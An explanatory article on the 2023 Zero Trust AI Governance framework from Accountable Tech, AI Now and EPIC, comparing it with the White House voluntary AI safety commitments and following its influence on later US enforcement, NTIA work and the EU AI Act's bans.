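# The Zero Trust AI Governance framework and voluntary AI safety commitments

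## The White House commitments of July 2023 and the groups that rejected them

Three American organisations, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published the policy framework *Zero Trust AI Governance* on 10 August 2023. They urged US lawmakers and regulators not to leave AI companies to police themselves. Three weeks earlier, on 21 July, seven of those companies had made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. These were public promises that carried no legal penalty if broken. The three organisations saw the industry moving towards self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and check their own rules, and offered the framework as the alternative.

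### Who signed, and when

The July signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House had prepared for the commitments in May, when the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the July fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. This group was more mixed than the first, since Nvidia is best known for chips and Adobe for design software, and few of the eight were competing to build the most capable general-purpose model. Apple signed last, in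 July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

### The eight commitments

The full July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which sorts the commitments under safety, security and trust.

Two of the commitments come under safety. In the first, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. They agreed to give "significant attention" to whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, helps find and exploit software flaws, can copy itself, or produces bias and discrimination, and to what it can do once connected to tools or physical equipment. They also agreed to draw on independent experts and publish their testing procedures. In the second, the companies agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards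 and exchanging information about emerging risks and attempts to get round safeguards.

The security commitments are narrower. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment. These promises do not prevent a company from deliberately publishing its weights. The companies also promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes.

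Four commitments come under trust:

- Companies would develop ways for people to tell that audio or visual content came from an AI system, through watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or provenance data (a record of its origin), along with tools for checking whether a given item came from their own system. Written text is not covered.
- They would publish a report with each significant new model, setting out its safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
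- They would prioritise research on the societal risks of AI, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
- They would support the use of advanced AI on problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats, and back education and training for students and workers.

Some of these promises are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An outsider can check whether a model report or a bounty programme exists. It is harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise to "prioritize" research, because the text does not specify how much money, staff or output would be enough. The security promises are specific, but they concern conduct inside the company that the public cannot observe.

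The official summaries were also somewhat stronger than the text of the commitments. According to the July fact sheet, the companies would test their systems "before their release". In the detailed red-teaming commitment, they promise a testing regime "for all major public releases", and the word "before" appears only in the preamble, as part of a general duty. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden described companies "making the results of these assessments public", but the text lets them withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible, but each company decides when it applies.

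### Which models, and for how long

Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes the announcement as notable for its explicit focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable level so far released.

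Because of that focus, the model-specific promises covered no product then on the market. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that they would not apply to new systems that were only as capable as GPT-4 nor, it seemed, to narrow-purpose systems. The restriction applies to five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, protection of weights, bounties, watermarking and public reporting. The other three, on information sharing, societal research and using AI for the public good, do not depend on any particular model.

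The word "current" is also ambiguous. Suppose that in 2024 a signatory releases a model better than GPT-4 but weaker than a rival's newest one. If "current" means as of July 2023, the company has committed to red-teaming the model and reporting on it, but if the frontier moves with each release, it has committed to neither. The list of named models favours the July 2023 reading, though the text is not explicit.

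The White House changed the threshold for the September signatories. Under its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the model-specific promises cover models more powerful than the most advanced one that *the company itself* had produced. The change makes sense for a company well behind the leaders, because the July promises applied only to models above the industry frontier, and such a company might never have released one. The September text is looser in other places. Companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they share information as their contractual obligations allow. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which announced Apple's signature, does not specify which threshold Apple accepted.

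In the second clause, the companies say they intend to keep the commitments until regulation on "substantially the same issues" takes effect. The commitments therefore have no fixed end date, but they were meant from the start to be replaced by law. A federal statute would clearly qualify, but the clause doesn't specify whether a state or European law would, or who decides when the overlap is substantial enough.

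### A first step, without a referee

In the July document, the White House called the voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. At the announcement, Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" but said that new laws and regulations would still be necessary. In September the administration described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" and said that it was drafting an executive order, a presidential directive to federal agencies. When Apple joined, nine months after that order was issued, the White House was calling the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The later wording suggests a more permanent role for the commitments, but one phrase in a fact sheet is weak evidence of a change in policy.

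The companies agreed to begin immediately, but the text sets no deadlines for specific actions, appoints nobody to check progress, and attaches no consequence to failure. O'Brien and Miller (2023) quickly reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. EPIC made the same observation three days later in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

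### Three organisations and their first responses

Accountable Tech campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies through legislation, regulation and direct pressure. The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and the concentration of power in the industry. EPIC works to protect privacy, open government and democratic values.

All three groups commented on the July commitments well before they published the framework, and two of them began with praise. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), co-founder Nicole Gill applauded the administration and called independent testing, watermarks and public reporting "important first steps". But Gill also raised an objection that the framework later developed, arguing that voluntary safeguards could not replace executive and legislative action and that companies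 should prove their products safe before deployment rather than after the damage is done.

EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, appreciated the administration's effort but said "we both agree that voluntary commitments are not enough" for the largest technology companies (EPIC, 2023). Her "both" included the White House, which she was holding to its own stated position. EPIC wanted Congress and federal regulators to set enforceable rules.

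The sharpest response came from Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute. In the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, Kak objected that the list came from a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors". Kak also argued that companies will volunteer for measures that suit "business as usual", so the list left out competition and treated privacy and bias mainly as subjects for research. Kak said that robust research on both already existed and that accountability was missing. Better enforcement of the eight promises would not answer this criticism, because it concerns which promises companies are willing to make.

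Accountable Tech and EPIC were close to the general mood. Common Dreams (2023) collected reactions from the day of the announcement, and most were similar. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, welcomed a "modest, but necessary, step". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, also welcomed the commitments and asked for enforceable accountability measures. Hardly anyone in July argued that the promises were enough. People disagreed about how far to rely on the promises in the meantime and what kind of law should follow.

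### The release of the framework

The three groups timed their publication for the day before DEF CON 31, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House had announced in May, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), that the convention would host a public red-teaming exercise. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to let attendees attack their models on a platform built by Scale AI. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the organisers expected thousands of security researchers. The exercise was separate from the July commitments, which only four of the seven participating companies had signed by then. In both cases, however, companies opened their systems to inspection because the White House had asked them to, on terms they had accepted.

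In the press release, Accountable Tech (2023) presented the framework as an "antidote to self-regulation". The proposals rest on three principles: enforce existing laws now, adopt bright-line rules (rules that plainly permit or forbid something), and place the burden on companies to prove that their systems are not harmful.

The name comes from computer security. Older network defences check people at the perimeter and largely trust whoever is already inside, while a zero-trust system verifies every user continually and trusts none by default. The three groups applied this idea to the companies that build AI. The framework does not define the term, and its closest explanation is a remark that "blind trust" in the benevolence of industry leaders "is not an option". Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC who helped write the framework, was more explicit in CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust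 framework to protect the public*, saying that the aim was to flip the premise that companies can and should regulate themselves. Continual verification resembles the demand that companies keep proving their systems safe, but the framework's outright bans have no real counterpart in zero-trust security.

Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) says that "self-regulation will fail to forestall AI harms", and that so will any regime that "hinges on voluntary compliance". It acknowledges that industry leaders had taken "a range of voluntary steps" but does not name the White House agreement, and none of the links in the PDF edition, the AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), leads to it. The text therefore does not quite support reading the framework as a direct reply to the July commitments. Timing does not explain the omission, because the PDF links to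 a letter that other civil society groups sent to the White House on 3 August, almost two weeks after the companies signed.

The groups objected to voluntary commitments and also to forms of regulation that industry leaders had embraced, such as slow procedures and complex regimes that rely mainly on auditing. They would also have objected to a binding law of that kind.

The explicit contrast appeared instead in the press release and news coverage of the framework. In the press release, Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, said that "voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable regulation", using the White House's own term for the promises. Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech rejected the idea that "we should entrust Big Tech to write their own rules". Nobody in the release mentioned the July agreement by name. CyberScoop made the comparison, reporting the companies' promises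 of the previous month and then the groups' view that what the private sector had volunteered was not enough. The groups had therefore rejected relying on voluntary commitments to govern AI. They had not called for companies to abandon the eight promises, and some of the measures in them, including public documentation and standards for marking AI-generated media, reappear in the framework as legal requirements.

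## What the framework demands, principle by principle

The seven-page framework's three principles call on different actors. Federal agencies could enforce existing laws without waiting for Congress, but most of the bright-line rules would need new legislation. Companies would bear the burden of proof, although someone in government would still have to judge the evidence they submitted.

### Enforcing existing law

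The groups put enforcement first because they saw delay as an industry tactic. They said executives had played up the threat of human extinction, asked Congress for a new agency and praised slow-moving proposals while racing to release new systems. Agencies could already act under existing law. CyberScoop noted that in April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, had joined three other federal bodies in promising to apply that law to automated systems.

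Accountable Tech's version of the framework names seven anti-discrimination statutes, including the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The groups wanted agencies to enforce them whenever an AI tool automates unlawful discrimination. In consumer protection, they wanted the FTC to pursue scams, false claims about AI products and abuses of privacy. The remedy they singled out as a real deterrent was forcing companies to delete algorithms trained on ill-gotten data. Unlike a fine, a deletion order takes away the product a company built. The AI Now Institute's PDF edition links to the FTC's 2022 action against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers over sensitive data about children.

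On competition, the groups accused the largest companies of tying products together, signing exclusive deals, using restrictive licenses and buying up data. They wanted the FTC and the Justice Department to use their full existing authority while Congress wrote new antitrust laws.

The last demand concerns Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The groups argued that it should not protect generative AI, because a chatbot produces new text, whereas Section 230 covers content supplied by somebody else. They cited the law's authors in support and asked officials to file briefs in lawsuits that would settle the point. The views of a law's authors do not bind a court, so judges might still reject the argument even if the government made it.

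Enforcement of this kind mostly comes after the damage. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) acknowledges that large technology companies can treat fines as a budgeted expense and that agencies often learn of harms from journalists or whistleblowers. The FTC's entire 2023 budget was $430 million. The framework calls enforcement a "first step", and most of what would be new is in the other two principles.

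### Bright-line rules

The framework favors bright lines because they are easier to enforce. A regulator can show that a company broke a ban more easily than that it managed a risk badly. The groups wrote that complex regimes may be "strong on paper" but in practice strengthen the industry's leaders, overburden small businesses and get in regulators' way.

They called for a complete ban on five practices:

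- emotion recognition, or the use of biometrics (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) to infer psychological states;
- predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will occur or who will commit them;
- remote biometric identification, including facial recognition in public spaces;
- social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or characteristics;
- fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers, including independent contractors.

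Some of these rules are easier to apply than others. A camera system that identifies passers-by clearly breaks the ban on remote identification. The term "fully automated" is less clear, because an employer could add a manager who approves whatever the software recommends. The framework does not specify how much human judgment would take a system outside the ban.

The framework would also let companies collect or process sensitive data only to the extent strictly necessary for a product or service the person had requested. It takes its definition of "sensitive" from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. It would prohibit all surveillance advertising, most secondary uses of personal data, most disclosure of that data to third parties, and the collection of biometric data in education, workplaces, housing and hiring. The groups thought the largest companies owed much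 of their dominance to the data they held, so they expected these rules to weaken those companies as well as protect privacy.

The most drastic proposal is structural separation, a rule that bars a company controlling essential infrastructure from owning businesses that depend on it. Dominant cloud providers could not own, or hold a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. The framework names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as having captured the cloud market, and all three had signed the July commitments. Each would have had to give up either its cloud business or its large-scale commercial AI business. The phrase "beneficial interest" seems broad enough to cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

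The groups pointed to precedents in railways, banking and telecommunications, and the PDF links to *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, an article by Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the framework appeared. They argued that owning both the infrastructure and the AI gave each company a reason to rush out unsafe products. The competition argument is easier to accept than the safety argument, because independent developers would still want to release products before their rivals. The framework also does not define "dominant" or "large-scale", and a bright-line rule would need both definitions. Two further rules would stop gatekeepers from favouring their own AI products and from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers.

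### The burden of proof

The third principle is meant to spare users and underfunded agencies from having to prove harm. Before deploying a system, a company would have to document how it looks for reasonably foreseeable harms and how it proposes to reduce them, and show that the system works as intended and as advertised. Regulators could ask for more testing, inspections, disclosures or modifications before approving the system. A public version of the documents would go into a federal database. The exact duties would depend on the type of system and the company's role in the supply chain.

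Every system would also have to provide five protections from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: safety and effectiveness, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

After deployment, companies would assess the system's effects on civil rights and privacy every year, with independent audits and public results. They would also run a complaints process, report serious risks quickly and tell people when they were dealing with AI. Generative systems would have to meet new standards for marking the origin of AI-made media, which the groups described as "far from a panacea". The framework would also ban using generative AI to spread sexual deepfakes without consent, deceive people to keep them from voting, or impersonate someone for gain or to defraud.

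### The comparison with drug approval

The groups took US drug regulation as their model for placing the burden on companies. They described the process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) roughly as follows:

1. A company screens thousands of compounds and selects a few promising ones.
2. It tests them on animals and documents their composition and safety.
3. It applies to the FDA for permission to test a drug on people, and submits detailed plans for the trials.
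4. If the FDA agrees, the company runs three phases of clinical trials.
5. The company applies to sell the drug, and an FDA team reviews the research and decides whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use.
6. After approval, the company must label the drug properly, disclose side effects and monitor the drug's effects. Significant changes need further approval.

About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market. Drug companies are liable when they fail in their duties, but not when a doctor is negligent or a patient misuses the drug. The framework does not specify whether AI developers should have the same protection when somebody misuses a model.

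The groups borrowed the FDA's principle that a company needs evidence of safety before it sells a product, but they were "not necessarily" calling for an "FDA for AI". They thought AI governance would have to be much faster and more flexible. Ben Winters of EPIC likewise told CyberScoop that the groups were not endorsing a new regulator.

American drug law adopted that principle after a disaster. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving the most capable AI models, recounts how a manufacturer in 1937 cleared a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine, which nobody had tested for toxicity, contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than a hundred people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The manufacturer had chosen its own tests, and the groups worried that AI companies would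 do the same.

### How well the comparison holds

To examine its own analogy, the AI Now Institute later gathered doctors, lawyers, computer scientists, former officials and others who knew the FDA or AI, and asked them whether the country needed an FDA for AI. According to the institute, many participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form", though the group had not tried to reach a consensus.

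Their main difficulty was with general-purpose models. The FDA assesses a drug against a particular disease, using measures of success that it and the manufacturer agree on. Regulators could do something similar for an AI product with a defined use, such as detecting signs of illness. They could not list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, and its developer may make few specific, testable claims. The institute suggested that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for these models. It still wanted developers to document these models and their training data, because companies that build products on a model need that information for their own assessments.

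The comparison with drug regulation has other weaknesses. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and the institute found that the agency's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. AI has no equivalent approval step before release, and developers keep changing AI systems afterwards, whereas a drug stays the same. Doctors and insurers can refuse a bad drug even when the FDA has approved it, but few people in the AI supply chain have a professional duty to the person affected. For example, a job applicant usually has no say in which screening tool an employer buys. The FDA is also vulnerable to industry influence, since company fees paid for 65 per cent of its work by one 2022 estimate.

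Others have been more willing to apply this approach to general-purpose AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. *Certified Safe* draws on aircraft certification instead. Under its scheme, a developer would need a regulator's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would write a list of safety requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each. The developer could deploy the model only after passing and under stated conditions.

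This scheme fills in much that the framework leaves out, but it does not resolve the AI Now Institute's objection. The scheme's five main challenges include writing a complete list of safety requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them, the same problems that made the institute doubt whether drug-style approval could work for general-purpose models. Another challenge is that companies might use a powerful model internally without permission. The framework is meant to cover every stage of a system's life, but most of its specific duties apply before or after deployment, so a company that kept a model for its own use might avoid many of them.

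Approval would also have to survive in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that it could, partly because a licensing procedure gives developers legal safeguards even if the First Amendment protects the output of language models. The AI Now Institute was more cautious. After the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws, the institute advised Congress to spell out the powers of any new regulator. The framework falls far short of that advice because it doesn't even name the regulator.

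The idea still has supporters. In October, Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, wanted an FDA-style approval system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before dangerous systems are "used or deployed", wording that seems to include internal use.

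### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The model-specific July commitments do not apply, because the software is not a generative model more powerful than the industry frontier. If the company had signed, it would still have promised to prioritise research on bias in general, but it would not have promised to test this product.

Under the framework, agencies could use civil rights and disability law to investigate the hiring tool. The tool could not make hiring decisions on its own, and scoring facial expressions in video interviews would violate the bans on emotion recognition and on biometric data in hiring. Before selling it, the company would have to document foreseeable harms and show that the rankings worked as advertised. Afterwards, it would face annual civil rights assessments and third-party audits, and applicants would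 have to know that the tool was in use. If a recruiter reads only the applications that the software ranks highest, the software alone has rejected the rest, even though a person makes the final choice. The framework leaves open whether that counts as fully automated hiring.

For a July signatory that has just finished a language model more powerful than any yet released, the White House commitments are more specific than the Zero Trust framework. They list biological, cyber and self-replication risks for the company to examine, but they set no standard the model must meet before release. The company could find a dangerous capability, keep the details private and release the model without breaking its promise.

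Under the framework, a company would have to account for serious harms before deploying a model, and regulators could demand changes before approving it. The framework gives a general-purpose language model as one of its examples but does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication among the harms to test for. A regulator could treat all three as reasonably foreseeable, but it would have to work out the tests itself. If Google developed the model, structural separation would prevent it from owning the model while it remained a dominant cloud provider, regardless of the test results.

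### Who judges the proof, and by what standard

The framework never defines "not harmful". Suppose the hiring tool advances 50 per cent of male applicants and 42 per cent of equally qualified female applicants, and the recruiters it replaces had a wider gap. A regulator could reject the tool because it disadvantages women, or approve it because it is fairer than the recruiters. The groups say drug regulation requires companies to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, but their own principle refers only to harm, so it is unclear whether a benefit could offset a harm.

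No single body would decide whether a model could go on sale. The groups were wary of a new agency because they thought the industry was using the idea to gain time, and existing agencies do have relevant expertise. Employment regulators, for example, know discrimination law. But a general-purpose model spans every agency's jurisdiction, and somebody would have to make that decision.

By July 2026 a different approach to regulation was under discussion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might converge on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The framework's objection to outsourcing key parts of regulation to industry could apply to such a body, depending on who controlled it.

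The groups' demand for annual audits is consistent in principle with their distrust of regimes that rely mainly on auditing. Their strongest criticism was of first-party audits, which a company conducts on itself, and second-party audits, which it buys from a contractor. The framework calls for audits by independent third parties with full access to data, in addition to bans and pre-deployment checks that would apply anyway.

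The framework does not specify who would choose or pay its auditors. In a 2023 essay, the AI Now Institute described third-party auditors as having no contract with the company they examine. If companies hired the framework's auditors, these would be second-party audits by the institute's own definition. The institute also complained that auditors had no agreed standard of harm, and contrasted their work with inspections in which a regulator checks for a specific violation. An auditor could check whether a company had broken one of the framework's bans, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether a system was "not harmful".

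### The assumptions behind the proposal

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the framework with four other American proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier* to find the conditions each needs in order to succeed. For each proposal, they asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how, and then examined how the answers fitted together. A proposal that gives a task to auditors, for instance, assumes that capable auditors exist.

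The other four proposals were OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to frontier risk; *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by 24 scholars; California's SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that the governor vetoed in 2024; and four US senators' framework on extreme risks. CSET chose them to represent different sectors and did not rank them on merit. Zero Trust AI Governance was the only one not aimed mainly at frontier systems.

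The framework was also the only proposal that did not assume that identifying and tracking frontier risks before they cause harm is an effective technique. Narayanan and colleagues connected this with its attention to consumer protection and civil rights, which the other proposals did not cover. They also cautioned that a proposal may lack an assumption only because it did not address the matter explicitly. This caution applies here because the framework requires companies to identify foreseeable harms before deployment and monitor risks afterwards, though it does not set out a method for the dangers particular to frontier models.

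CSET's doubts about capacity are more damaging to the framework. Four of the five proposals depended on a government able to do technical work such as setting standards, and four depended on an adequate supply of third-party auditors. The framework needs regulators who can evaluate companies' evidence and auditors who can examine their systems every year. Narayanan and colleagues pointed to a shortage of scientific and technical talent in the United States, limited government resources, and the political will needed to face companies that lobby against regulation. They also cited research showing that auditors often lack independence and work to poorly defined standards. Even if companies had to produce the evidence, the government would still need enough skilled people to tell when it was inadequate.

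## Who took up the framework, and what became of its demands in law

Narayanan and colleagues chose *Zero Trust AI Governance* as the civil-society proposal in their comparison. Journalists also covered the framework, a former president recommended it, and a federal agency quoted it. Several laws and bills resemble parts of it, but it is hard to show that the framework caused any of them, and most of the cases below have an earlier or simpler explanation.

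### Early readers

Like CyberScoop, the payments trade publication PYMNTS covered the release. Its article, *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*, reported that the groups were sending their proposal to lawmakers and industry groups. It presented the proposal as a response to the White House commitments, though the framework itself never makes that connection. The article also said the groups equated self-regulation with no regulation, which is a little stronger than the framework's prediction that self-regulation would fail. It included an opposing view from Shaunt Sarkissian, who runs a company called AI-ID and wanted the industry to work out rules with lawmakers.

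In another article that August, which the AI Now Institute excerpted on its website, Sarah Myers West criticised how companies asked for regulation. Myers West argued that OpenAI always added a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that left out everything it was already selling. The July commitments about specific models had a similar gap.

In the autumn, two reading lists included the framework. Pitt Cyber, an institute at the University of Pittsburgh, recommended it as a proposal that "holds nothing back". On 3 November 2023, EPIC (2023) announced that Barack Obama had included it in a public list of books, articles and podcasts on AI. Obama described the list as "a range of viewpoints", so he was recommending that people read the framework, not endorsing its bans. The list appeared days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, too late to affect the order.

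Counting later uses of the phrase "zero trust AI governance" would exaggerate the framework's reach. The *Executive guide to zero-trust AI governance* (2026), from the security vendor WitnessAI, applies the phrase to software inside a business, where each model or agent must be authorized at every step. This use is closer to the original meaning of "zero trust" in computer security and has little to do with regulating the companies that build AI.

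### The NTIA report and the objection to licensing

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, made the most substantial official use of the framework in March 2024. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability, quotes the framework's central sentence on the burden of proof. The agency agreed that those who release AI systems "should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed", and that this responsibility should last for a system's whole life.

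The NTIA then did not go nearly as far as the framework. It considered certification, in which an independent body confirms that a system has met criteria set in advance. The agency thought a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers, but that mandatory certification for all systems would be impractical because AI would end up in so many products. It cited the security firm Trail of Bits, which had argued that common definitions of AI are too broad to separate it from other software. This is a serious difficulty for the framework, which calls for at least some proof for every AI system. Someone would have to set the amount even for a spam filter, which might need very little.

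More commenters to the NTIA supported licensing only high-risk foundation models. OpenAI, one of these supporters, proposed licences for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", the kind of qualifier Myers West had complained about.

Other commenters told the NTIA that licensing would protect the companies already in the market. Engine, which represents startups, warned of a "regulatory moat" around large companies. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork over many sales, while a startup has to pay before it has sold anything. The International Center for Law & Economics added that requiring approval could delay fixes to products already in use. The NTIA left the dispute unsettled, concluding that the benefits of requiring proof before release had to be balanced against easy entry into the market.

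The framework's competition rules address this objection, although the groups did not write them for that purpose. A new company would still have to pay for the evidence, but under structural separation it would no longer compete with the owners of the servers it rented.

This answer works only in part. Structural separation would not make safety tests cheaper, and because OpenAI and Anthropic were not dominant cloud providers, it would leave them as established developers protected by the same barrier to new competitors. It would also cut off a source of money for challengers, because cloud companies have been among the largest investors in independent AI developers. And it depends on Congress passing both the approval process and the separation rule. If lawmakers dropped the separation rule, which would face the fiercest lobbying, Engine's objection would apply in full.

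### The same demands in later work

The three groups kept working together. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. Kak and Myers West, the AI Now Institute's co-executive directors, replied that a "long list of proposals" could not replace enforceable law. They wanted rules that would keep the market fair, protect vulnerable people from the most harmful uses, and make companies show that their products are safe before release. All three demands were already in the framework. They also objected to the senators' proposal to spend $32 billion of public money on AI research and development, because they thought it risked consolidating the industry further.

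EPIC (2024) says that it and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report" on 20 May in response to the roadmap. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), an edition of that report, lists thirteen contributors, including Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC. Axios (2024) quoted the report's warning that a legislative process with "industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public.

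The shadow report is good evidence that the groups kept to their argument and found many more allies for it. It is weaker evidence that the 2023 document was influential, since the same organisations held these views before they wrote it. The AI Now Institute's 2024 study of drug regulation follows more clearly from the framework, because it examined an analogy the framework had used.

### Existing law, from Rite Aid to 2025

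In December 2023, four months after the framework appeared, the FTC brought the kind of case it had called for. According to the complaint, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in Black and Asian communities than in white ones. Employees followed customers around the store, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, and once stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had loaded it with poor-quality images and had failed to train its staff properly.

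The commission needed no AI statute for this because it could rely on its long-standing power over unfair business practices and an earlier data-security order against the company. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The framework had singled out this deletion remedy as a deterrent. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and pointed out that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

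The case supports the groups' claim that agencies could act at once, but it also shows how late such action can come. The system had run for about eight years before Rite Aid switched it off, and the FTC took another three to reach a settlement. The ban applied only to Rite Aid, whereas the framework would have stopped every shop in the country from identifying passers-by. There is also little reason to credit the framework with the outcome, because the conduct ended in 2020 and the FTC was already ordering companies to delete algorithms before 2023.

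Federal priorities changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week. In April he told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal results, even without proof of intent. Plaintiffs often need this theory to challenge an algorithm, because software has no intent and its developers rarely write down a plan to discriminate. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of existing FTC orders and of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to remove those that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews.

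Some enforcement continued. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, and demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. It remained willing to pursue false advertising and risks to children, but federal work on algorithmic discrimination, the first item on the framework's list, lost much of its support.

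The framework had urged officials to file briefs in AI liability cases and support people seeking redress. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*. It also reported that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, so some of the pressure had moved to the states. Enforcing existing law doesn't require a vote in Congress, so a new president could reverse course without one.

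### Bright lines in Europe and California

The European Union has come closest to the framework's list of banned practices. Its AI Act prohibits eight kinds of AI use, and those prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Practice the framework would ban | Treatment under the EU AI Act |
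|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Banned when it predicts that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Remote biometric identification | Banned for police use in public in real time, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing grave threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
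| Social scoring | Banned when it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated harm to a person |
| Fully automated hiring, firing and management | Not banned; hiring and worker-management systems count as high-risk and carry duties such as human oversight |

Four of the five practices therefore appear on the European list, but in narrower form. A shop that reads its customers' emotions would break the framework's rule but not the European ban. Police could still use software that predicts which streets will have burglaries, because the ban concerns predictions about individuals. The word "solely" in the ban creates the same problem as "fully automated" in the framework, because a police force could add one other fact about the suspect and argue that the ban no longer applied.

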